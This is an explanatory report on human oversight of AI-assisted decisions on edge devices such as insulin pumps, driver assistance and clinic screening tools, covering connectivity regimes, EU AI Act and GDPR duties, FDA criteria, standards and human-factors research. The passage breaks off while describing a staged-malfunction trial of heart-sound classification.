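# Human oversight of AI-assisted decisions on edge devices

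## AI on the device and people who check it occasionally

An edge deployment is an AI system that runs inference on or near the device that collects the data, whether or not it also uses a cloud service. Inference is the step in which a trained model turns an input, such as an image or a sensor reading, into an output. The "edge" is the outer part of a computer network, far from its central data centres. Developers usually train the model centrally and then install it on the device. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes, in guidance that took effect in July 2026, that many devices keep a connection to the cloud for new model versions, monitoring data or fallback support.

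Three examples show the range of these devices. An automated insulin delivery system for people with type 1 diabetes reads glucose from a sensor on the body, predicts how the level will change and adjusts the pump's background dose, often while the wearer sleeps. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this system as one of its worked cases of human oversight. A driver-assistance system in a car recognises lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, and warns, brakes or steers. An industrial controller reads a motor's vibration and stops the motor when the vibration passes a limit. *Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge* (Rüb and Gerhards, 2026) proposes this sort of local reflex even for devices too small to run a language model.

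The driver of an assisted car has to watch the road throughout. The wearer of the pump and the plant engineer check only at intervals or when an alarm sounds, as does nearly everyone who supervises such devices from a distance. This is occasional oversight. Engineers have long studied a closely related arrangement called supervisory control, in which a machine closes its own control loop and a person occasionally changes its instructions. A slow link does not make such a machine unstable, because the fast feedback stays inside it, but it does delay when the person learns what happened and can respond.

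### Why inference moves to the device

The most obvious reason to run AI on the device is delay. Rüb and Gerhards put the round trip between a small device and an AI agent in the cloud at 100 to 500 milliseconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels roughly 3 to 14 metres. Their paper is conceptual and includes no measurements, they work for a vendor and a consultancy, and real delays vary with the network. Even so, any delay in that range is poorly suited to emergency braking.

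Limited bandwidth is one reason to process data on the device. When a camera or vibration sensor produces more raw data than a weak or expensive link can carry, the device extracts a few features and sends only those. Privacy is another reason, since a glucose trace or a video of a living room cannot leak in transit if it stays on the device. The Canadian guidance warns, however, that many devices ship with cloud services switched on by default, and that local processing can itself expose data to an attacker who gets hold of the device. The last reason is that a pump or a controller has to keep working when the network fails.

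Local inference limits the model to a size that fits in the device's memory. According to Rüb and Gerhards, a microcontroller typically has less than 512 kilobytes of working memory. The reasons for running a model locally also make it harder to oversee. If the device sends only extracted features, a person elsewhere cannot check the original signal. Data kept on the device for privacy are also unavailable to that person. If the device keeps making decisions during a network failure, nobody outside the room can see it doing so. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists delayed oversight among the risks of offline operation, along with autonomous systems acting faster than people can intervene, but it offers no measurements of either risk.

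### The connectivity regimes C0 to C4

How soon a remote person learns of a decision depends on the device's connection. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, sort deployments into five regimes, from cloud-connected to air-gapped, and identify the updates, threats and safeguards possible in each. Their taxonomy does not cover who can see a decision or how soon, so the right-hand column below is an inference from their definitions. A sync window is the period when a mostly offline device exchanges records, commands and updates with a central system.

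| Regime | Link and place of inference, after Feretzakis and Papaspyridis | Who can see a decision, and how soon (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | Persistent broadband; inference in the cloud or split between cloud and device | A person at the device at once; a person elsewhere within seconds, if anyone is watching |
| C1, edge-assisted | Cloud within reach, but delay or privacy keeps the computing local; cloud as fallback | A person at the device at once; a person elsewhere within seconds to hours, for whatever the device uploads |
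| C2, offline-capable | Works offline and synchronises periodically; inference fully local | A person at the device at once; a person elsewhere at the next sync window, hours to weeks later |
| C3, disconnected with controlled updates | No routine two-way connection; updates by controlled media or one-way gateway; inference fully local | A person at the device at once; a person elsewhere when someone carries the records out, or through a gateway that points outwards |
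| C4, air-gapped | No physical connection to outside networks; every transfer by hand; inference fully local | A person at the device at once; a person elsewhere only after a manual export or a journey to the device |

Immediate oversight requires someone to be present and the device to display what it has decided. Neither condition holds for an insulin pump at three in the morning. The outcome then depends on the safe default, which is what the device does while no person is available.

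The one-way gateways in C3 show a distinction that is hidden in the other regimes: seeing a decision and being able to change it are separate powers, and a link can provide one without the other. These gateways are hardware that passes data in only one direction. If the gateway points inwards, the device receives updates but returns no records. If it points outwards, a remote specialist can read every decision but send nothing back.

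Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call the taxonomy "our proposal, not an established standard", and there are reasons to treat it as provisional. They wrote it for generative assistants in the Internet of Things, and they disclose that their company develops commercial software in the area. Their experiment, on a Raspberry Pi 5 cut off from the network, approximates only C4 and does not compare the regimes. The five regimes also do not form a strict scale, because C0 and C1 may have identical connections and differ only in where inference runs. A C0 system that does all its inference in the cloud is not an edge deployment. A car may also move from C1 to offline operation when it enters a tunnel. The definitions do apply to devices that generate no text, since they depend on the connection and the place of inference, and they give a short way of saying how isolated a device is.

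### Who does the overseeing

The on-site user is the person beside the device who sees its output and can act at once: the wearer of the pump, the driver, or the machine operator. On-site users often have no technical or clinical training. For example, a parent without medical education may run a child's insulin system. But on-site users have context that no log contains. A pump wearer who feels shaky and sweats has reason to doubt a reassuring glucose reading.

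A remote reviewer checks the device's decisions from elsewhere, usually later and with less context. For insulin delivery, the reviewer is typically a clinician who opens aggregated reports in a web portal. In the schedule Gaube and colleagues describe, this happens every quarter, or sooner after a safety incident. The weaknesses they identify are gaps in the logs from syncing errors and unrecorded events such as exercise or illness.

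The organisation that owns the fleet, such as a hospital group or a haulage firm, oversees both. It seldom looks at individual decisions, but it chooses which model runs on which devices, what the devices log, how often they synchronise and who reads the records. Under the Canadian guidance, such organisations should keep an up-to-date inventory of what each device does, what could happen if it fails and whether it can be controlled manually.

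These roles do not specify how much anyone checks. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, distinguishes oversight while the system runs from oversight at a later inspection, and checking every output from checking samples. The overseer may be an employee who uses the system for work or an outside third party.

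The running example is an invented clinic whose screening device makes 1,000 decisions a month, 40 of them wrong. A nurse, the on-site user, sees each result as it appears. A specialist, the remote reviewer, goes through the records at one sync window a month. The clinic is a C2 deployment in the table.

### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues, researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law, developed their framework from the Dagstuhl seminar. They define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of an AI system sufficiently, through monitoring and, where needed, intervention. Because the activity must be deliberate, somebody has to assign the role and train the person for it, so a nurse who happens to notice an odd result is not an overseer under their definition.

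They then divide oversight into layers. Real-time oversight means watching the task continuously and halting, modifying or overriding single outputs before they cause harm. Systemic oversight means looking at many cases together, often over days or weeks, then recalibrating, retraining or redesigning the system, or changing how people use it. Compliance oversight enforces regulatory and contractual duties. They define the compliance layer as monitoring in real time too, but in their diagnostic radiology example it consists of periodic audits and reviews after serious incidents, which is more believable.

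The radiology case shows how the layers work together. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI's reading of a head scan overrides it immediately. Senior radiologists and safety staff meet weekly or monthly to look for clusters of overrides, jumps in the alert rate or changes after a software update, and they can suspend the tool. Regulators and compliance officers can restrict or withdraw it. The layers describe roles, so one person may work in several. People in different layers also have to share information. For example, a radiologist who spots a recurring fault reports it to the people who can retrain the model.

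On a weakly connected device, the real-time layer consists only of people on site. The specialist in the clinic example cannot be part of it, however skilled, because they read the records monthly, after any harm to patients has already occurred. If there is no on-site user, no one oversees the device in real time. Flags between layers are also delayed. A nurse's report of a suspicious pattern stays on the device until the next sync window unless she phones someone.

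The framework organises the problem but has little empirical support so far. Sub-teams of the co-authors filled in its template for four domains (hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and diagnostics) and found that doing so revealed hidden dependencies and unclear responsibilities. This is some evidence that the template helps people analyse a system, but the exercise did not measure whether using it reduced harm.

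### What counts as effective

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three senses in which oversight can be effective. The least demanding is handover, in which a person steps in when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. On an edge device, this includes both takeover, where a person takes control of a running task such as steering, and escalation, where the system passes a single case to a person to decide. In both cases, the person needs to understand the situation quickly enough to act on it.

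Detecting errors requires more of the person, because the device may give no sign that anything is wrong. The person has to notice the bad output and decide whether to override it, which means rejecting, changing or stopping the system's decision or action. Success depends on how visible the error is, the person's ability and whether the available intervention works.

Synergy is the hardest to achieve. It requires appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, often enough that person and system together do better than either would alone. This is the only sense that counts false overrides (replacing a correct output with a wrong one) against the overseer. Someone who catches a few errors but replaces a larger number of correct outputs with wrong ones makes the outcome worse.

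What must be true of a person for any of this to succeed? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, answer with four conditions, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if all four are met:

- Epistemic access: the person has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation", including what the system is doing, what the risks are and which interventions exist.
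- Causal power: the person can establish a sufficient causal connection to the thing that matters, whether that is the system itself or its effects.
- Self-control: the person can decide for any available course of action and follow through with it.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, with due weight for the interests of everyone concerned.

The conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the context. Sterz and colleagues argue that knowledge, causal power and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so effectiveness is responsibility plus the right intentions. They present this as one workable definition among several, and it assumes that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. *Don't blame me* (2026), a later experiment, gives the definition some indirect support. Participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice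 felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash, than participants who had a meaningful choice. These results describe participants' perceptions, so they do not show that a meaningful choice prevents crashes.

### What an intermittent link weakens

Epistemic access is the first thing lost, and the remote reviewer loses most of it. Gaube and colleagues observe that monitoring degrades when the relevant cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems, and the wait between syncs can cause all three. The specialist learns of a result weeks later, when the patient has gone, and has only what the device logged. The nurse can see the patient, but she may have no way to look anything up or ask a colleague, and she sees only one clinic's results, while the fleet owner could compare fifty. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis make the related point that language models'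 fluent but unsupported answers are most dangerous offline, because users cannot cross-check them.

The remote reviewer also loses causal power as the connection to the device gets worse. Sterz and colleagues use the term pseudo-option for a control that only seems to influence the system, such as a broken stop button. A stop command on a specialist's screen is close to a pseudo-option if the device will not receive it for three weeks. The specialist can still change future decisions by having the model retrained or withdrawn, and can sometimes repair a past one by recalling the patient. An on-site user keeps full causal power as long as the controls work locally. This is why the Canadian guidance calls for kill switches and overrides that work regardless of what the AI does.

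An overseer's self-control depends more on how the work is paced than on the link to the device. Sterz and colleagues describe a fleet of autonomous vehicles that is so uneventful to watch that a normal person's mind wanders, and oversight then fails even though every control works. A monthly review avoids constant watching, but the reviewer has to go through a month of records in one sitting, and tiredness may weaken oversight in a similar way.

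Fitting intentions depend little on connectivity but are at risk from role conflict, which arises when the person who oversees the system also relies on it to get through the day's work. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness, when the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable. A nurse with a full waiting room also faces a conflict, since every result she stops to question keeps the next patient waiting.

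Another difficulty is that the four conditions apply to one person at a time. Sterz and colleagues allow for shared responsibility where several people each meet the conditions, but for simplicity they leave out responsibility that belongs only to a group. In the clinic, the nurse and the specialist may well each meet only some of the conditions. The nurse can act on a result but may not know that it is wrong, while the specialist may recognise the error too late to prevent its effects. By the strict definition, neither is effective. Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as distributed from the start, so their account can better accommodate such a pair, provided that what the specialist learns reaches the nurse in time for the next patient with the same problem, which it often will not with one sync window a month.

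## What law and technical standards require

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets binding rules on human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. A system can qualify in two ways. It can have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recognising faces at a distance. It can also be a product covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party assessment, as many medical devices do.

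The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. In the clinic example, the manufacturer of the screening device is the provider and the clinic is the deployer. Neither has oversight duties under the high-risk rules yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation published in the Official Journal on 24 July, postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. It did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26, which matter most for oversight.

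### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that overseers must be able to do, each "as appropriate and proportionate". The article has no special rules for small devices, so a manufacturer has to infer what each ability means for such devices.

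Overseers must first be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including spotting anomalies. The nurse needs to know which kinds of patient the manufacturer tested the device on and which image faults cause it to make errors. She also needs to know whether the lens is dirty, how old the model is, and when the device last synchronised. A status line on a small screen can show all this. But some anomalies, such as a slow rise in the share of positive results, appear only across many cases, so somebody has to look through stored records to find them.

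Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available evidence contradicts it. This requirement is modest because the provider must support awareness of the bias but does not have to show that the bias is small. A paragraph in the training material might satisfy the letter of the requirement. Experiments on automation bias bear on whether awareness changes what people do.

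The third ability is to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. A device with three coloured lights could meet this requirement if the user knows exactly what amber means, because "probably diseased" and "image too poor to judge" call for different actions. The word "available" allows some leeway for a manufacturer whose chip cannot run elaborate explanation software, but the chip's limits would be a weak excuse for an unintelligible output, since the manufacturer chose the chip.

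Overseers must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A nurse can disregard a result by acting on her own judgement. Reversal is harder when a device acts physically. An overseer can't take back a dose of insulin, so for a pump, reversal has to mean refusing or changing the next dose.

Finally, human overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Stopping the AI should leave the insulin pump delivering a preset background dose, because a person with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin for long. The stop control also has to work on the device itself, since a remote command may have to wait for the next sync window.

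Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance without their active involvement, usually by matching faces on camera. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. If a camera at a stadium gate runs face matching locally and the link to the control room is down, a guard working alone must take no action on a match, because nobody can provide the second verification.

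### Instructions and competent people

The abilities described in Article 14 depend on information that Article 13 requires the provider to supply. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, and the known circumstances that may lower that accuracy. They must also describe the oversight measures and, where appropriate, the system's performance on particular groups of people. If the manufacturer of the clinic's device knows that poor lighting makes it less accurate, stating only that it is right 96 per cent of the time would not be enough.

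The instructions must cover the hardware the system needs, its expected lifetime, and what maintenance it requires and how often, including software updates. An edge device that becomes unreliable without a quarterly update should therefore come with a warning, so that the buyer can check whether its connection allows these updates. The information must also be accessible to deployers. The phrase "an appropriate digital format or otherwise" permits a website, but an online-only manual is hard to call accessible in a clinic that is offline for weeks.

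Article 13 does not require an explanation of every output. Providers must describe the system's explanatory features "where applicable", so a device may have none if deployers can still interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions are for the deployer, which is the clinic as an organisation, and Article 13 does not require that the nurse receive them.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence and training correspond roughly to what Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues call epistemic access. Authority is part of what they call causal power, because the nurse needs both permission to reject a result and a control that lets her do it. The provision has no equivalent of their condition of fitting intentions, so a clinic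 could appoint a well-trained nurse, measure her by the number of patients she sees, and still appear to comply.

Deployers must also monitor the system as the instructions describe. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. A fleet owner whose devices are mostly offline therefore needs a way to tell local staff at once to stop using them, such as a telephone call. Deployers must also report serious incidents immediately and keep records.

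Article 26 requires the deployer to choose the person who oversees the system, and the Act requires member states to set penalties for infringements. The complaint in *AI's human in the loop means you*, an opinion column by McClune (2026), that nobody says who the overseer is or how anyone will enforce the requirement is therefore only partly fair. The Act does not specify whether the overseer must be near the device or how much working time oversight should get, and these choices most affect oversight at the edge.

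### Whether occasional oversight can satisfy Article 14

Article 14 sets no frequency for human checks. It requires oversight measures commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, so a device whose mistakes are mild and easy to correct should need less attention than one whose mistakes injure people. People must be able to oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use", which for a screening device may be years, long enough for many monthly checks. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The two-person rule also supports this reading, because it suggests that lawmakers said so explicitly when they wanted people to check every output before anyone acted on it.

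Other parts of the text support the opposite reading. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks, and a monthly review does this mainly for later patients. A specialist who reads the records weeks afterwards cannot decide "in any particular situation" to disregard the output. The reference to autonomy also counts against unattended devices. A pump that adjusts doses by itself all night has more autonomy than a device that advises a nurse, so it should have stronger oversight measures, yet it gets less human attention.

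Article 14 could be read to require that a person actually looks at the system's results, or only that a person is able to act when it matters. The second reading fits the text better, because the article describes what people must be enabled to do. On that reading, occasional oversight can comply if someone can learn of an error and act on it before serious harm follows. The clinic does better on this test than its monthly review suggests, because the nurse sees each result and can reject it while the patient is still there.

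If the clinic removed the nurse and let patients screen themselves, all 40 wrong results a month would reach patients directly. If these were spread evenly across the month, they would wait an average of about two weeks for the specialist. That oversight might be commensurate with the risk of a disease that develops over years, provided the clinic can recall patients, but not with the risk of one that can blind or kill within days. For the pump at night, compliance would depend mainly on measures the manufacturer builds in, which Article 14 expressly allows. An alarm that wakes the wearer comes closer to human oversight than dose limits, which reduce the risk without a person overseeing the pump.

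It is also unclear whether each overseer must have all five abilities or whether the "natural persons" in Article 14 may share them. The nurse cannot monitor across cases and the specialist cannot intervene in time, so they can meet the requirement only if sharing is allowed. The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" favours sharing.

No court has settled these questions because the duties do not apply yet. The European Commission (2026) plans to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements to accompany its guidelines on classification. It acknowledges that the classification guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

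### Which edge devices the rules reach

Whether Article 14 applies to a device often depends on the definition of "safety component", which the European Union changed in the Omnibus. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. AI used only for convenience, efficiency, performance optimisation or ordinary quality control does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A vibration sensor that schedules maintenance to save money is therefore probably not a safety component, while one that stops a motor before it can injure a worker has a safety function.

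Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this definition is independent of those in other product laws, as the law firm Arthur Cox points out. The label a part carries under machinery law therefore does not settle its status under the AI Act. The Commission published the draft on 19 May. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

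Under another new exclusion, a third-party assessment does not make a product's AI high-risk if the assessment is required solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. Without this exclusion, a harmless device could have been classed as high-risk just because it had a wireless transmitter.

The Omnibus moves the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I, where the AI Act applies directly, to Section B, where most of the Act does not. The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, including Article 14 on human oversight, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Lawmakers also listed four other articles for the Commission to carry over, on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, but they did not list Article 26, which requires deployers to assign a competent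 overseer. Machine builders will therefore have to ensure that people can oversee AI with a safety role. The factories that run the machines will not acquire the Article 26 duty by this route, though workplace-safety law may impose something similar.

Medical devices stay in Section A. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 because a product law, such as the Medical Devices Regulation, already gives equal or better protection. The Commission may therefore reduce the AI Act duties of the screening device's manufacturer, including those under Article 14, but the clinic's duty under Article 26 to assign competent people remains.

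The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes (consolidated text, Osborne Clarke, 2026). Someone who wears a pump at home, or the parent of a child who wears one, therefore has no duties as a deployer. A diabetes clinic that reviews the data may have some, but its staff are not there at night. Most of the legal burden therefore falls on the manufacturer, through the design of the pump.

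| Device | Oversight duties on the manufacturer | Article 26 duties on the user | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic screening device that needs third-party assessment | Articles 13 and 14, unless the Commission limits them | Yes, on the clinic | 2 August 2028 |
| Insulin pump of the same class, worn at home | The same | None on the wearer | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | Through the Machinery Regulation | None by this route | By 2 August 2028 |
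| High-risk driver assistance in a car | Through vehicle law, which is to incorporate matching requirements | None by this route | No fixed date |
| Camera that identifies faces at a distance | Articles 13 and 14, with the two-person rule | Yes, on the organisation using it | 2 December 2027 |
| Camera that only counts visitors | None under these articles | None | Not applicable |

Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the relevant date may keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. The exemption ends if the manufacturer significantly changes the design, and for systems intended for public authorities it ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest. Edge devices often receive new AI models by software update, but the Omnibus does not specify whether a retrained model counts as a significant design change.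 If it does, manufacturers have a reason to avoid updating ageing AI models.

Article 4 already requires providers and deployers to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who operate AI systems, including systems outside the high-risk class. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

### When the output counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers automated decisions whether or not the system is classed as high-risk. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their data if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when a contract requires such a decision, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person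 can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data.

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. The Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the lender took the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because SCHUFA, which understood the score, would have taken no decision, and the lender could not have explained the score.

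The case concerned one company's score and another company's contract, so applying it to a device inside a single clinic is an inference, but the reasoning carries over fairly naturally. If the nurse sends patients home whenever the screen shows a negative result, the device's output could count as the decision even though she is in the room. A high acceptance rate would not prove this, because even someone who examines every result should accept most of them from a device that is right 960 times in 1,000. Better evidence is whether she looks at anything besides the output and is free to depart from it.

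Occasional oversight also has a different role under the GDPR than under Article 14 of the AI Act. A specialist who reviews results a month later took no part in the original decisions, so the review cannot make them any less automated. But the specialist can provide the human intervention that a patient later demands, if the clinic has kept enough information to properly reconsider the decision.

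### The American test of independent review

In American law, human judgement matters at an earlier stage, in deciding whether software is a medical device at all. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, clinical decision support software is not regulated as a device if it meets four criteria. One is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The criteria are binding because they are in the statute. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it currently applies them in its nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it revised in January 2026.

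Independently reviewing the basis for a recommendation requires more than the third ability in Article 14, which is to interpret the output correctly. Someone can know what "high risk, 80 per cent" means without being able to judge whether it is justified. To make that judgement, a clinician needs the patient's data, the reasoning or evidence behind the recommendation, and enough time to review them. The review must happen before the clinician acts on the recommendation, so a monthly check by a specialist would come too late.

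That question does not arise for most devices in this field, because another of the criteria excludes software that analyses medical images or signals from sensors, which covers a screening camera and a glucose monitor. The exemption is also limited to software for health professionals, so a pump that takes instructions from its wearer does not qualify. The FDA regulates such products as devices however well a person can review their outputs. A small bedside tool that matches a patient's record against published treatment guidelines is more likely to qualify. Software that fails the American test becomes subject to device regulation, whereas a high-risk system's failure to meet Article 14 is a breach of a legal duty.

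### Technical standards for human oversight

Technical standards are voluntary, but some have legal effect in the EU. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight. A system that complies with a finished standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers only after the Commission accepts the standard and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. An authority that doubts the system then has to show that it breaks the law.

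The standard for oversight is prEN 18229-3, part 3 of the series *AI trustworthiness framework*. It is still a draft, as the prefix "pr" indicates. BSI published the British version, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), as a draft for comment on 30 July. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry, the document provides terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It is not specific to any sector, so manufacturers of pumps and cameras, for example, would work out for themselves how it applies to devices with small screens and intermittent connections.

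The draft may also matter for machinery, because the Omnibus lets manufacturers rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards for the corresponding machinery requirements until machinery has its own AI standards. Lawmakers cited late standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

ISO/IEC 42105, an international guidance document on human oversight of AI systems, was in final production in June 2026. Following it does not by itself give a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. The Commission prefers to build on international standards where they fit, but requests new European ones where the international standards' aims differ from the Act's, as it did for quality management. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, also has a guideline on Article 14.

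### Canada's guidance for edge AI

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's July 2026 guidance, written specifically for edge devices, creates no legal duties but is more concrete than Article 14. The Centre recommends independent kill switches and overrides for every autonomous or safety-relevant edge system, whether or not a regulator would call it high-risk. It also advises organisations to test these controls regularly, but gives no interval. Article 14 requires a means of stopping the system but does not mention routine tests after installation, which could reveal a stop button that had failed unnoticed.

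Under the guidance, organisations that use AI to control physical equipment should identify each point where the AI interacts with it, work out the worst outcome if the AI fails there, and confirm that a fallback exists that does not rely on the AI. If none exists, they should add one in hardware, such as an emergency stop or a valve that a spring closes when the power fails. Such a fallback protects people even when nobody is watching, so it suits occasional oversight. Organisations should also decide in advance which actions, especially high-impact ones, need human approval before the AI starts them. On an offline device, someone on site has to give that approval, or the action has to wait.

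Operators should learn to recognise unreliable output, interpret alerts and take manual control. This goes further than the awareness of automation bias in Article 14, because a trainer can test these skills. The guidance closes with an exercise in which an organisation takes one real device and asks what it decides by itself, which inputs influence those decisions, what happens if it fails or an attacker compromises it, and what fallback exists if the AI stops working or staff can no longer trust it. In the clinic, answering the last question would show whether the nurse has another way to screen patients when the device is out of service.

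## Why occasional overseers miss errors

The laws and standards on oversight rely on a person noticing when an output is wrong. Article 14 names one obstacle to this, automation bias. Psychologists and engineers have described several more. A long gap between checks makes some of these obstacles worse but has little effect on others.

### Attention and rare errors

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, fades within a single session. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. The nurse in the clinic example largely avoids this problem because she sees one result at a time, with a patient in front of her. The specialist's monthly sitting is riskier because 1,000 records at 20 seconds each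 take about five and a half hours. Spreading the work over several days would help, since the problem comes from the long sitting and not from the long gap between checks.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. People tend to give up sooner when most searches turn up nothing. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a related concern that when AI sorts scans by risk, a reading list with an unusually high share of cancers may subconsciously shift the radiologist's threshold for reporting one.

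Only four in every hundred results the nurse sees are wrong. Someone who checks less often sees the same proportion of errors but learns more slowly. A specialist who samples 25 records a month has about a 36 per cent chance of seeing no errors that month, and may conclude that the device makes none.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking a system less than its reliability warrants, usually because other work competes for attention. A nurse whose device is right 960 times in 1,000 has good reason to spend her effort elsewhere, but she may keep doing so after a dirty lens or a faulty update has made the device less accurate. Long intervals between checks make complacency worse because errors are discovered late or not at all. If nobody tells the nurse which patients the device got wrong, she will not know that it has made any errors.

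Automation bias occurs within a single decision. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a standard definition that covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a pump wearer ignores shakiness because no alarm sounded. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong output, as when a nurse refers a healthy patient because the screen shows a positive result.

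How often someone checks has little direct effect on this bias, which depends more on what they see first. A remote specialist is also exposed to it, because they open a record that already contains the device's result and the nurse's acceptance of it, and only then look at the image.

### Situation awareness and skill

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what a system is doing, why, and what is likely to happen next. People pick this up as they perform a task, so someone who steps in later has to reconstruct it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers in the 1990s who described people as performing poorly "out of the loop" mainly meant that those people lacked information.

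Infrequent checks make errors harder to recognize because the overseer may not know what has changed since the last check. A specialist who reviews a clinic's results once a month may not know that the clinic has replaced a lamp or begun inviting older patients. Either change could explain a rise in positive results, but only the new lamp would suggest a fault. A driver taking over from an automated car faces the same problem within seconds, and researchers measure it as the time needed to take over.

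Overseers also lose skill gradually when they rarely practice. Bainbridge observed that operators of automated plants take control when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than normal but have had less practice. She also found it ironic that engineers install a machine because it does the job better than a person, then ask the person to check that it is doing the job well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarizes her argument as "Oversight degrades the overseer" and applies it to current AI.

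*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. It compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. The doctors were using AI as an aid rather than supervising it, but a supervisor would need the skill they appear to have lost.

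Whether occasional oversight erodes skill depends on what the overseer does between checks. A specialist who reads images every day in another job stays in practice, but a nurse who used to screen patients by hand and now only reads the device's results falls out of practice, even though she sees every result.

### The heart-sound trial

Few experiments have tested what happens when a medical AI system deteriorates during use. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues staged such a failure and reported the results in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). Their 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians, were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident doctors and 11 more experienced doctors.

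Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations by hand so that accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first block of ten recordings to 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent in the next three blocks. In the last block they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, which gave attentive listeners a second clue that something was wrong.

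Half the participants saw the recommendation first. The other half had to commit to a classification before seeing the recommendation and could then revise their answer. Psychologists call this technique cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about the case before they can rely on the machine.

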